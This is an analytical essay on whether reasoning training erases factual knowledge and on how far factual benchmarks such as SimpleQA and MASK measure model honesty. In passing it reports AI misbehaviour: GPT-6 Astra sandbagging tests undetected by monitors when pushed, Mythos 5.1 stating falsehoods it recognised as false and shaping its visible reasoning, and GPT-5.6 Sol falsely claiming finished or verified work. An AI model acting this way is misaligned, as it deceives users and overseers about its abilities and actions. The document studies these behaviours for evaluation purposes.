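They also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on trivia questions, with a line of filler in place of the reasoning, followed by the correct answer. Recall on TriviaQA dropped to about 26%, far below the original model's 45.2% with reasoning switched off.

*Beyond Reasoning* has stronger controls. Its researchers trained three instruction-following models to answer without written reasoning and rewarded only correct answers. They used 10,000 training questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, 5,000 from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and 2,000 from SimpleQA. They then searched for test questions that resembled a training question, had another model judge whether each pair asked for the same fact, and deleted the test question if it did. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions.

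| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Training on one set of questions also raised scores on the others, except when SimpleQA was the training or test set. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions helped much less on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

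To find out where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers per question from each model before training. They then looked at the Natural Questions test items that the model got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. Training fixed about 52% of these errors when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in at least 65. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models found the correct answer to nearly as many questions as the trained ones. The researchers conclude that training mostly raised the probability of answers the models already had.

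Training also fixed 6% to 13% of the failures for which no correct answer had appeared in 128 samples. Some of the correct answers were probably just rare, because an answer with a 1% chance per sample would be missing from all 128 about 28% of the time. Better guessing could explain other fixes, since training also teaches a model what kind of answer a set of questions requires.

Part of the overall gain may come from grading. People checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after and found that the grader had wrongly rejected 11 of the earlier answers and five of the later ones. If that difference is typical, about six points of the gain came from answers being easier to grade. That would be most or all of the gain on PopQA but less than half of the 13 to 16 point gain on Natural Questions.

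The method fails when a model almost never answers correctly. On SimpleQA, the models were right at most about one time in 20, so training had few correct answers to reward. All three SimpleQA changes are small enough to be due to chance.

None of these models was larger than 72 billion parameters, and *Beyond Reasoning* concerns direct recall rather than reasoning. Even so, the two studies make it unlikely that reinforcement learning in itself harms recall. Its effect seems to depend on what the developer rewards and on the starting model. When the developer rewards only mathematics, the training does not penalize a loss of factual recall.

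### A test that separates the explanations

A researcher who wants to know what happened to particular facts needs two checkpoints, saved copies of the weights, from just before and just after the reasoning training. The test then has five steps:

1. Ask both checkpoints the same questions with the same prompt and grader, and count the changes in each direction.
2. Take the questions that only the earlier checkpoint got right and ask the later one again, this time requiring an answer. A few worked examples in the prompt can prevent failures of format.
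3. Ask each question that is still unanswered many times, with settings that let the answers vary.
4. For those still missing, offer the correct answer among several options.
5. Retrain a copy of the later checkpoint and measure how quickly the remaining facts return.

Because reasoning can bring out facts that direct answers miss, the researcher should run steps 1 to 4 with reasoning both on and off.

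Suppose a model answers 450 of 1,000 questions correctly before training and 420 afterwards, because it loses 100 correct answers and gains 70. The table tracks the 100 lost answers.

| Test of the later checkpoint | Answers that return | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | | 100 |
| Answer required | 40 | 60 |
| Repeated sampling | 30 | 30 |
| Recognition among four options, corrected for guessing | 10 | 20 |

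The model could already produce the first 40 answers, but it declined to give them or didn't finish its response. The next 30 are still in the weights, but some other reply is now more likely.

In the recognition test, the model chooses correctly on 15 of the 30 remaining questions. If it recognises *g* answers and guesses evenly among four options for the rest, it should get *g* + (30 − *g*) / 4 right. Setting this equal to 15 gives *g* = 10. This estimates how many answers the model recognises, but we can't tell which five of the 15 correct choices were lucky guesses.

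That leaves only 20 answers that may reflect erased facts, or 2% of all questions and about 4% of those the model could answer before. The published scores would show a three-point fall, which matches neither these 20 answers nor the 100 that disappeared.

Recovered and recognised answers can also be lucky guesses. To estimate how many are, researchers can run the same steps on questions that the earlier checkpoint consistently failed. If repeated sampling also produces a correct answer for 5% of those questions, a few of the 30 recoveries are probably guesses. The 70 gained answers need the same scrutiny, because the later checkpoint may have gained them simply by attempting more questions.

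### Ruling out random changes

The same model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another, so some of the losses may not be caused by training. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 240 questions right, about 60 will go from right to wrong between any two runs, and about 60 will go from wrong to right. In the example, about 60 of the 100 losses could therefore be random variation between runs.

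Running the earlier checkpoint twice would show how large this effect is. A better control is to ask each question ten times before training and count a fact as known only if the model answers correctly at least, say, eight times. Random changes mainly inflate the early rows of the table. An answer the model gives half the time will almost certainly return under repeated sampling, so few of the last 20 would be there by chance.

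Scores also fluctuate during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers to the same question. On average, models ended training failing up to 25% of a benchmark's questions that they had solved at an earlier checkpoint. This figure overstates what the models had reliably learned and then lost, because looking at more checkpoints makes it more likely to find a lucky success. The fluctuation is still a good reason to test several checkpoints near the end of training instead of only the last one.

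### How quickly do missing facts return?

Relearning is the only one of the five steps that can find a fact that no prompt brings out. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes such a test for reasoning skill. The researchers trained a model on repeated solutions, and its reasoning broke down when they then trained it to follow instructions. Its performance fell further than that of a model trained on the solutions once, and prompting it to reason recovered only 41% of the difference. The researchers counted the skill as lost, by a criterion they had set in advance.

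The researchers then trained the broken model on correct solutions to other problems. One update raised its score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap. Because these solutions might have retaught the model mathematics, the researchers also tried examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these examples closed the gap just as well. The researchers withdrew their earlier conclusion, because the model had lost the habit of reasoning in that format but kept its mathematical skill.

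The equivalent test for facts is to train a copy of the later checkpoint on questions that share no subject or answer with the 20 missing facts. If the model answers "Weghorst" again after training on questions about rivers and composers, its weights must still have held that fact, barring a rare lucky guess.

If the facts do not return, the researcher can teach them directly and count how many repetitions the model needs. The researcher should compare that count with the count for facts the earlier checkpoint never knew, matched for obscurity and type of answer. Much faster relearning would suggest that a trace had survived. This is weaker evidence than the facts returning on their own, because a model may learn a fact quickly when it already knows a lot about the people involved. Relearning at the same speed as new facts would be the best available evidence of erasure.

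### What outsiders can test on closed models

The first four steps require only sending questions and reading replies, so anyone with access to an older and a newer closed model can carry them out while the developer still offers both. Repeated sampling is harder to control. Ma and Hewitt, for instance, could not set how much GPT-5.2's answers varied once they had chosen a level of reasoning effort, though they could still have asked each question many times.

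Xi and colleagues note that interfaces that return only text give no access to a model's activations, so researchers cannot use probes through them. Researchers can test relearning only if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, and even then the developer decides which weights change and which training examples to accept.

The larger obstacle is that developers of closed models don't release checkpoints from just before and just after reasoning training. Tülu 3's intermediate versions are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run all five steps on them.

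gpt-5-thinking-mini scores two points lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA. An outsider could retest it on the questions that only o4-mini answered correctly, this time requiring an answer. If it got most of them right, caution would explain the lower score. If it still failed after repeated sampling and a recognition test, it would probably lack those facts, but it might never have learned them.

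## How far can factual scores show that a model is honest?

A factual score can show how often a model admits ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer, which is one part of honesty. It doesn't show whether the model believes what it says, because accuracy only measures whether answers match the facts. A model is honest when its assertions match its beliefs, so it can be honest and still give wrong answers, or give correct answers it doesn't believe.

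Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. Tests of honesty use a narrower, practical definition, under which a model believes an answer if it gives that answer consistently when the prompt doesn't push it towards another.

### Four kinds of answer

The World Cup question can produce at least four kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | What the model believes | What it says | Grade |
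|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Weghorst scored | "Wout Weghorst" | Correct |
| Sincere mistake | Van Dijk scored | "Virgil van Dijk" | Incorrect |
| Confident guess | Nothing definite | "Virgil van Dijk" | Incorrect |
| Statement believed false | Weghorst scored | "Virgil van Dijk" | Incorrect |

The three wrong answers have identical wording, so the grader has to mark them alike, even though one is an honest mistake and another is a dishonest statement of something the model believes is false. A correct grade doesn't establish honesty either. A model could guess correctly, or it could believe van Dijk had scored and name Weghorst in an attempt to mislead.

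Whether a confident guess is dishonest depends on the definition of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview treats honesty as a combination of asserting only what one believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not creating false impressions. A confident guess violates at least the first two. But if dishonesty means contradicting one's own belief, a guess is not dishonest, because there is no belief to contradict. The instructions also matter, since a model that offers its best guess under Epoch AI's "guessing game" prompt is not misleading anyone.

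Asking each question again in neutral wording can help sort the wrong answers. Suppose a model wrongly answered "Virgil van Dijk". If it gives the same answer ten times out of ten, it is probably making a sincere mistake, although some guessing habits are just as consistent. If it gives six different players, it was guessing. If it gives another answer, such as "Wout Weghorst", nearly every time, something in the original prompt may have led it to give an answer it did not believe. An ordinary closed-book question gives a model no obvious reason to do that, so mistakes and guesses probably account for nearly all wrong answers on SimpleQA.

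### The case for using factual scores as evidence

People reasonably expect an honest adviser to say when they don't know something. A user who gets an answer with no expression of doubt will assume that the model has grounds for it. Tests that penalise wrong answers therefore measure part of honesty. They do so on thousands of questions with known answers, and researchers don't have to work out what the model believes.

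Factual scores give the strongest evidence of honesty when two models have similar accuracy, as o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini do on SimpleQA. Greater knowledge can't easily explain why gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, gave far fewer wrong answers, since it also gave slightly fewer correct ones. Users are better off when it says "I don't know" than when it gives a false name or date.

A model's rate of wrong answers can change for reasons other than candour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, compares the SimpleQA scores of GPT-5's August and October versions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%, while abstentions fell only from about 5% to 4%. The net score dropped by five points, but the model was hardly less willing to admit ignorance. The fall in accuracy could also be chance, because the margin of error is about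 2.1 points if the two results are treated as independent.

### Knowledge alone raises the score

Suppose that model X knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 300. Its net score is 40. Model Y knows only 350 answers and says "I don't know" to the other 650, for a net score of 35. X has the higher score even though it never admits ignorance and Y never says anything false.

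The net score also rises more when a guessing model learns a fact than when an abstaining model does. Both gain a correct answer, but a model that used to guess wrong also has one fewer wrong answer. Learning 100 facts would raise Y's net score by 10 points and X's by 20.

Claude Fable 5 fits this pattern in *Behold Mythos!*, where it ranks first on the net score but 15th on hallucinations. The effect also complicates the claim in *Honesty & Hallucinations* that Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Mythos Preview's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was about 24 points higher than Opus 4.6's. That gain would raise the net score by about 24 points if the new correct answers replaced abstentions, and by about 48 if they replaced wrong answers, even if the model were no more candid about what it doesn't know.

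Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made a more general version of this objection in *Safetywashing*, a term they use for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They combined each model's results on common capability tests into a single score, then measured how strongly that score correlated with results on safety tests across dozens of models. Many safety tests correlated strongly with it, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions and which researchers had often treated as a measure of honesty.

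The paper predates the first reasoning models, so its correlations may not hold for current ones. A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because fewer false statements are good for users whatever the cause. But the developer should not credit the improvement to honesty if it happened because the model knows more.

This problem affects Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate less, because the rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. Model X has a rate of 100% and model Y a rate of 0%, which matches how candid they are. But a low rate doesn't show that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

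### When "I don't know" is a habit

A model can improve its scores on most of these measures by declining questions at random. Suppose it would get 300 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, and training makes it decline 400 regardless of whether it knows the answers.

| Measure | Answers everything | Declines 400 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 180 |
| Incorrect | 700 | 420 |
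| Net score | −40 | −24 |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 70% | 42% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 51% |
| Correct given attempted | 30% | 30% |

Both versions of the hallucination rate improve greatly, and the net score rises by 16 points. Only "correct given attempted", the share of attempted questions answered correctly, stays the same, because the model is no better at choosing which questions to answer. This share was about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, so gpt-5-thinking-mini probably did not abstain at random, unless it also knew many answers that o4-mini did not.

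Even a rise in correct given attempted can come from a crude rule. A developer might train a model to decline every question about a small town's founding date. Models usually get such questions wrong, so the rule would remove more wrong answers than right ones. To check for such a rule, a researcher could take 100 questions about founding dates and require an answer to each. Suppose the model gets 20 right. If it had declined all 100 when allowed to, it was reacting to the type of question, but if it had declined mainly the other 80, its abstentions tracked what it knew.

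In the first case, the model said "I don't know" to 20 questions that it could answer. If it could answer them consistently, those replies were false statements about itself, but a factual test marks them "not attempted", the same as real ignorance. A model might also withhold answers deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, but only when researchers pushed it to evade them. That is not evidence that Astra underperforms in this way on ordinary factual questions.

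### How well expressed doubt predicts errors

A reasoning model may also express doubt while it reasons. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined how such doubt relates to correct answers. The study used 15,282 reasoning traces (the text that models write before and with their answers) from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the models had reasoning training and others, mostly from the same families, did not. The questions came from six benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, visual puzzles and academic knowledge.

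A judge model, GPT-4o, read each trace and recorded whether it showed any of nine behaviours. One was acknowledging uncertainty. Another was confidence calibration, which in this study means that the certainty a model expresses fits the strength of its reasoning. For each behaviour *b*, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between traces with and without it, which they call lift:

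Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent)

Reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models. The lift was −13.9 points for text-only models and −16.1 points for models that also process images.

Honest doubt should produce a negative lift, since a model should express more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. If doubt were a perfect warning, every doubtful answer would be wrong and every other answer right, for a lift of −100. A lift of −13.9 means that doubt is a weak warning. For example, a model that was right 60% of the time overall and expressed doubt in half its traces would still be right in about 53% of the doubtful ones and 67% of the rest.

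Even that difference may come partly from the questions, because models tend to hesitate more over hard ones. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and compared attempts with and without doubt at the same problem. For the reasoning version, the difference was 0.6 points and not distinguishable from zero, so doubt did not show which attempts had gone wrong. The comparison across questions is more relevant to deciding whether to abstain, though, because a model that hesitates over hard questions can decline them on that basis.

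Confidence calibration had a lift of 79.6 points in text-only models, but reasoning models showed this behaviour no more often than the others. On MMLU-Pro, the most knowledge-heavy of the text benchmarks, they showed it slightly less often (40.9% against 46.7%). The 79.6 points probably overstate how useful the behaviour is, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer before it judged the trace and may have been more likely to label confidence as justified when the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely applied the label to lucky guesses, which counts against this explanation, but GPT-4o also determined which answers counted as lucky guesses.

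The study did not include short factual tests or any large commercial model. It also looked for doubt anywhere in a trace, while SimpleQA grades only the reply, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that doubts in the reasoning often don't reach the final answer. The results still weaken an argument that reasoning models are more honest because they sound more aware of their limits.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

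To measure honesty directly, a test has to establish what a model believes and then give it a reason to say something else. As Scale Labs' *MASK* explains, this is the design of Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, or MASK, which the company built with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. For most examples, the test works as follows:

1. The tester puts a direct question to the model three separate times, without pressure. One example is whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. If the answers differ, the model has no stable belief on the matter.
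2. If the answers agree, the tester asks two related questions. The answer counts as a belief only if the replies fit it.
3. The tester gives the model a new prompt that creates pressure to say otherwise. The pressure is often indirect, such as a role in which the truth would be unwelcome.
4. A judge model works out what each reply states about the matter.

A model is honest if what it says under pressure matches what it believes, and accurate if what it believes is true. A model that believed in the mammoths and kept saying so under pressure would be honest but inaccurate.

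Scale Labs keeps 500 examples private so that developers cannot train on them. They cover six kinds of situation.

| Situation | Share | What the prompt does |
|---|---|---|
| Facts given in the prompt | 27.0% | Tells the model facts privately and encourages a false account to the user |
| Well-known facts | 20.6% | Creates a reason to misreport something widely documented |
| Continuations | 20.6% | Asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods |
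| Disinformation | 12.4% | Asks for false material to spread |
| Doubling down | 11.0% | Tests whether the model stands by a falsehood it has already stated |
| Invented statistics | 8.4% | Invites false or altered numbers |

*The MASK Benchmark* by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), which introduced the test, found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Many leading models of the time readily contradicted their beliefs under pressure, although most scored well on tests of truthfulness. A factual score therefore can't be used as a measure of honesty.

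People wrote the MASK prompts to make models lie and tried them on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so MASK scores don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use. As with SimpleQA, the models used to select the prompts are at a disadvantage.

### Does MASK measure belief?

MASK infers a model's beliefs from consistent answers, but a model can answer consistently without holding a belief. A model that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. Its answers to two related yes-or-no questions would both fit that answer a quarter of the time, so it would appear to have a belief in about 6% of cases. A model with a strong habit, such as always answering "no" to unusual questions, would appear to have one far more often.

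The method can also miss information that a model holds internally. By MASK's criterion, Gemma 2 9B probably believes that BMW makes the Volvo B58 bus and is honest when it says so. Someone who trusted the probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" first would reach the opposite conclusion.

The belief and the statement also come from different prompts. Scale Labs removed prompts containing information that could legitimately change a model's belief, but a change of wording can also affect what a model recalls, so a contradiction may be a failure of recall rather than a lie. This matters less when the prompt supplies the facts, as in 27% of the private examples, because the model does not have to recall them.

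Another objection is that some of the false statements may not be assertions. A model that continues someone else's draft is not clearly speaking for itself, and a user who asks for disinformation knows that the result is false. These two situations make up a third of the private examples. A model that complies may harm others, but it isn't deceiving the user, so the score partly measures how readily a model carries out a bad request.

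How much a model knows can also affect its honesty score. Anthropic reports the fraction of prompts on which a model did not contradict its belief. If prompts without a stable belief stay in the total, a model with fewer beliefs has fewer chances to contradict itself. Suppose one model has stable beliefs on 500 of 900 prompts and contradicts 40% of them, or 200. Another has stable beliefs on 800 and contradicts 30%, or 240. The second model contradicts its beliefs less often, but its honesty score is 73%, compared with 78% for the first. A refusal never contradicts a belief, so a model that refuses often would also score well under this definition.

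### How developers classify factual tests

Anthropic placed factual questions under the heading "Honesty" in two earlier system cards. One card paired them with questions that rest on a false premise, and the other added a section on "multilingual factual honesty". The Mythos Preview card instead uses the heading "Honesty and hallucinations", with separate entries for factual hallucinations and MASK. The newer heading fits the evidence better because it doesn't imply that every wrong answer is dishonest.

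In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic goes further and reports separate conclusions for the two tests, which is just as well, because the card's measures do not agree:

- On AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1's net score was about the same as Mythos 5's and ahead of those of all other Claude models.
- On MASK, its honesty rate was lower than that of other Claude models since Mythos Preview. The test had 904 prompts, so the margin of error on its rate is at most about 3.3 points.
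- In an automated audit, it was somewhat more honest than its predecessors. AI investigators ran about 4,100 investigations, each usually containing many conversations. Mythos 5.1 invented the contents of files or user messages less often and made fewer false claims to have finished a task.

The fall in the MASK score came from prompts whose system message (the instructions a business gives the model before the user's first message) steered it towards a falsehood. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning described the claims as false and the request as low in harm.

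This explanation answers one of the objections to MASK, since a model that identifies a claim as false while reasoning has not simply failed to recall the truth. Reasoning that contains no such admission is less informative, because Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what its reasoning contains.

Whether writing a conspiracy story on request is closer to fiction or to lying depends on who reads it. A business that ordered the story knows that it is false, but a user who can't see the system message may take the reply as the model's own view. A closed-book test would not detect this problem, because Mythos 5.1 could correctly answer that the moon landing was real and still say the opposite under another prompt.

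OpenAI separates factual errors from deception more clearly, reporting the first under "Hallucinations" and the second under "Alignment" in the GPT-6 Astra card. The deception tests check what a model says about its own work. In one, researchers counted false reports about coding tasks, such as claims to have completed or verified work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements at four times Astra's rate. In another, the task needed an unavailable search tool, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

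These tests have an advantage over factual questions because the session record usually shows what the model did. If the model claims to have run a check that it never ran, the researcher doesn't need to test separately what it knows about the world. The model could still have lost track of its own actions, so a false report is not always a lie. OpenAI also chose tasks likely to bring out dishonesty and left out its standard instructions against it, so the ratios may differ in normal use.

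The card's hallucination test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI measures how often a new reply contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones.

The test is close to real use, but it gives little evidence of why a model improved. A reply can avoid the reported error because the model knows the fact, declines to state it, writes less, or makes a different mistake. The selection is also biased against the models whose errors users reported, which may include GPT-5.6 Sol.

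A model may also make fewer factual errors because it has access to sources. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, the updated model's replies were about 68% less likely than GPT-5.5 Instant's to contain at least one factual error. OpenAI attributes part of the model's greater reliability to better use of the sources it finds. Better use of sources helps users, but it isn't evidence that the model has more knowledge in its weights or is more honest. The 68% is a relative reduction, so the share of replies with an error could have fallen from 50% to 16% or from 5% to 1.6%.

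Google makes the narrowest claim for its closed-book test, SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues present it as a measure of parametric knowledge, and Google DeepMind (2025) cited the rise in accuracy from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro as evidence of better "factuality". Neither term implies that the model became more honest.

Whether a factual test is classed as a safety or a capability evaluation can affect the score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it offers users and capability evaluations at maximum effort. Moving a factual test from one category to the other would therefore change the model's reasoning effort, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, changing the effort often changed the share of wrong answers.

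### What a system card should disclose

A reader needs eight pieces of information to interpret a change in a factual score. The table compares them with what OpenAI and Anthropic state about the main factual test in two cards from September 2026.

| Information | What it helps to explain | GPT-6 Astra | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, incorrect and not attempted | Whether the model knows more or answers more often | No, only two error rates | Yes, as a chart |
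| Prompt | Whether the model was told to guess or to admit ignorance | Real conversations, with no example | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Changes in abstentions and unfinished answers | Mentions several settings | Not stated |
| Tools | Whether the model could look up answers | Not stated | No search or documents |
| Test version | Changes in difficulty | Internal set, no version given | Public part of AA-Omniscience |
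| Grader | Differences in how strictly answers are marked | Not named | Not named |
| Margins of error | Whether the change could be chance | Not given in the text | Mentions error bars |
| Older model rerun under the same conditions | Changes in the test setup | Compares GPT-5.6 Sol, without confirming a rerun | Compares earlier Claude models, without confirming a rerun |

The Mythos 5.1 card is more informative because its three grades show that the slightly lower net score is not simply due to a loss of knowledge. But the missing details make it hard to compare the result with other evaluators' results, such as the much lower score that Artificial Analysis gave the previous model.

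The Astra card supports the claim that the new model makes fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where earlier models had gone wrong. OpenAI adds that the improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, which many users will have. Without a count of abstentions, however, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater caution.

Google's December 2025 comparison shows why readers need all three grades to judge honesty: correct, wrong and declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 54.5% and, in the test by Haas and colleagues, an F-score of 55.6%. If both figures describe the same replies, the model attempted about 96% of the questions and got about 42% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 72.1%, but it could have answered the other 27.9% of the questions wrongly or declined them all. Its net score, the correct percentage minus the wrong percentage, could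 therefore be anywhere from 44 to 72. A reader could call the model well informed either way, but candid only if it declined the rest.

That announcement is too old to show what Google discloses now. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a Gemini 4 Argon card updated on 13 October 2026. The table also doesn't show each company's latest practice, because it covers only two cards from September. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists later additions, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra.

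Cards can also change after publication. Google DeepMind says in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) that it may update a card with new evaluations as it revises the model. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September, almost three weeks after publishing the card, because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. A card should therefore give the date and model version for every score, including scores for older models, which the developer may have updated since their release.

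For tests with public questions, developers could publish each model's replies and grades. Anthropic used 600 questions that are already online, so releasing the replies would not expose a private test. Readers could then compare Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 question by question.
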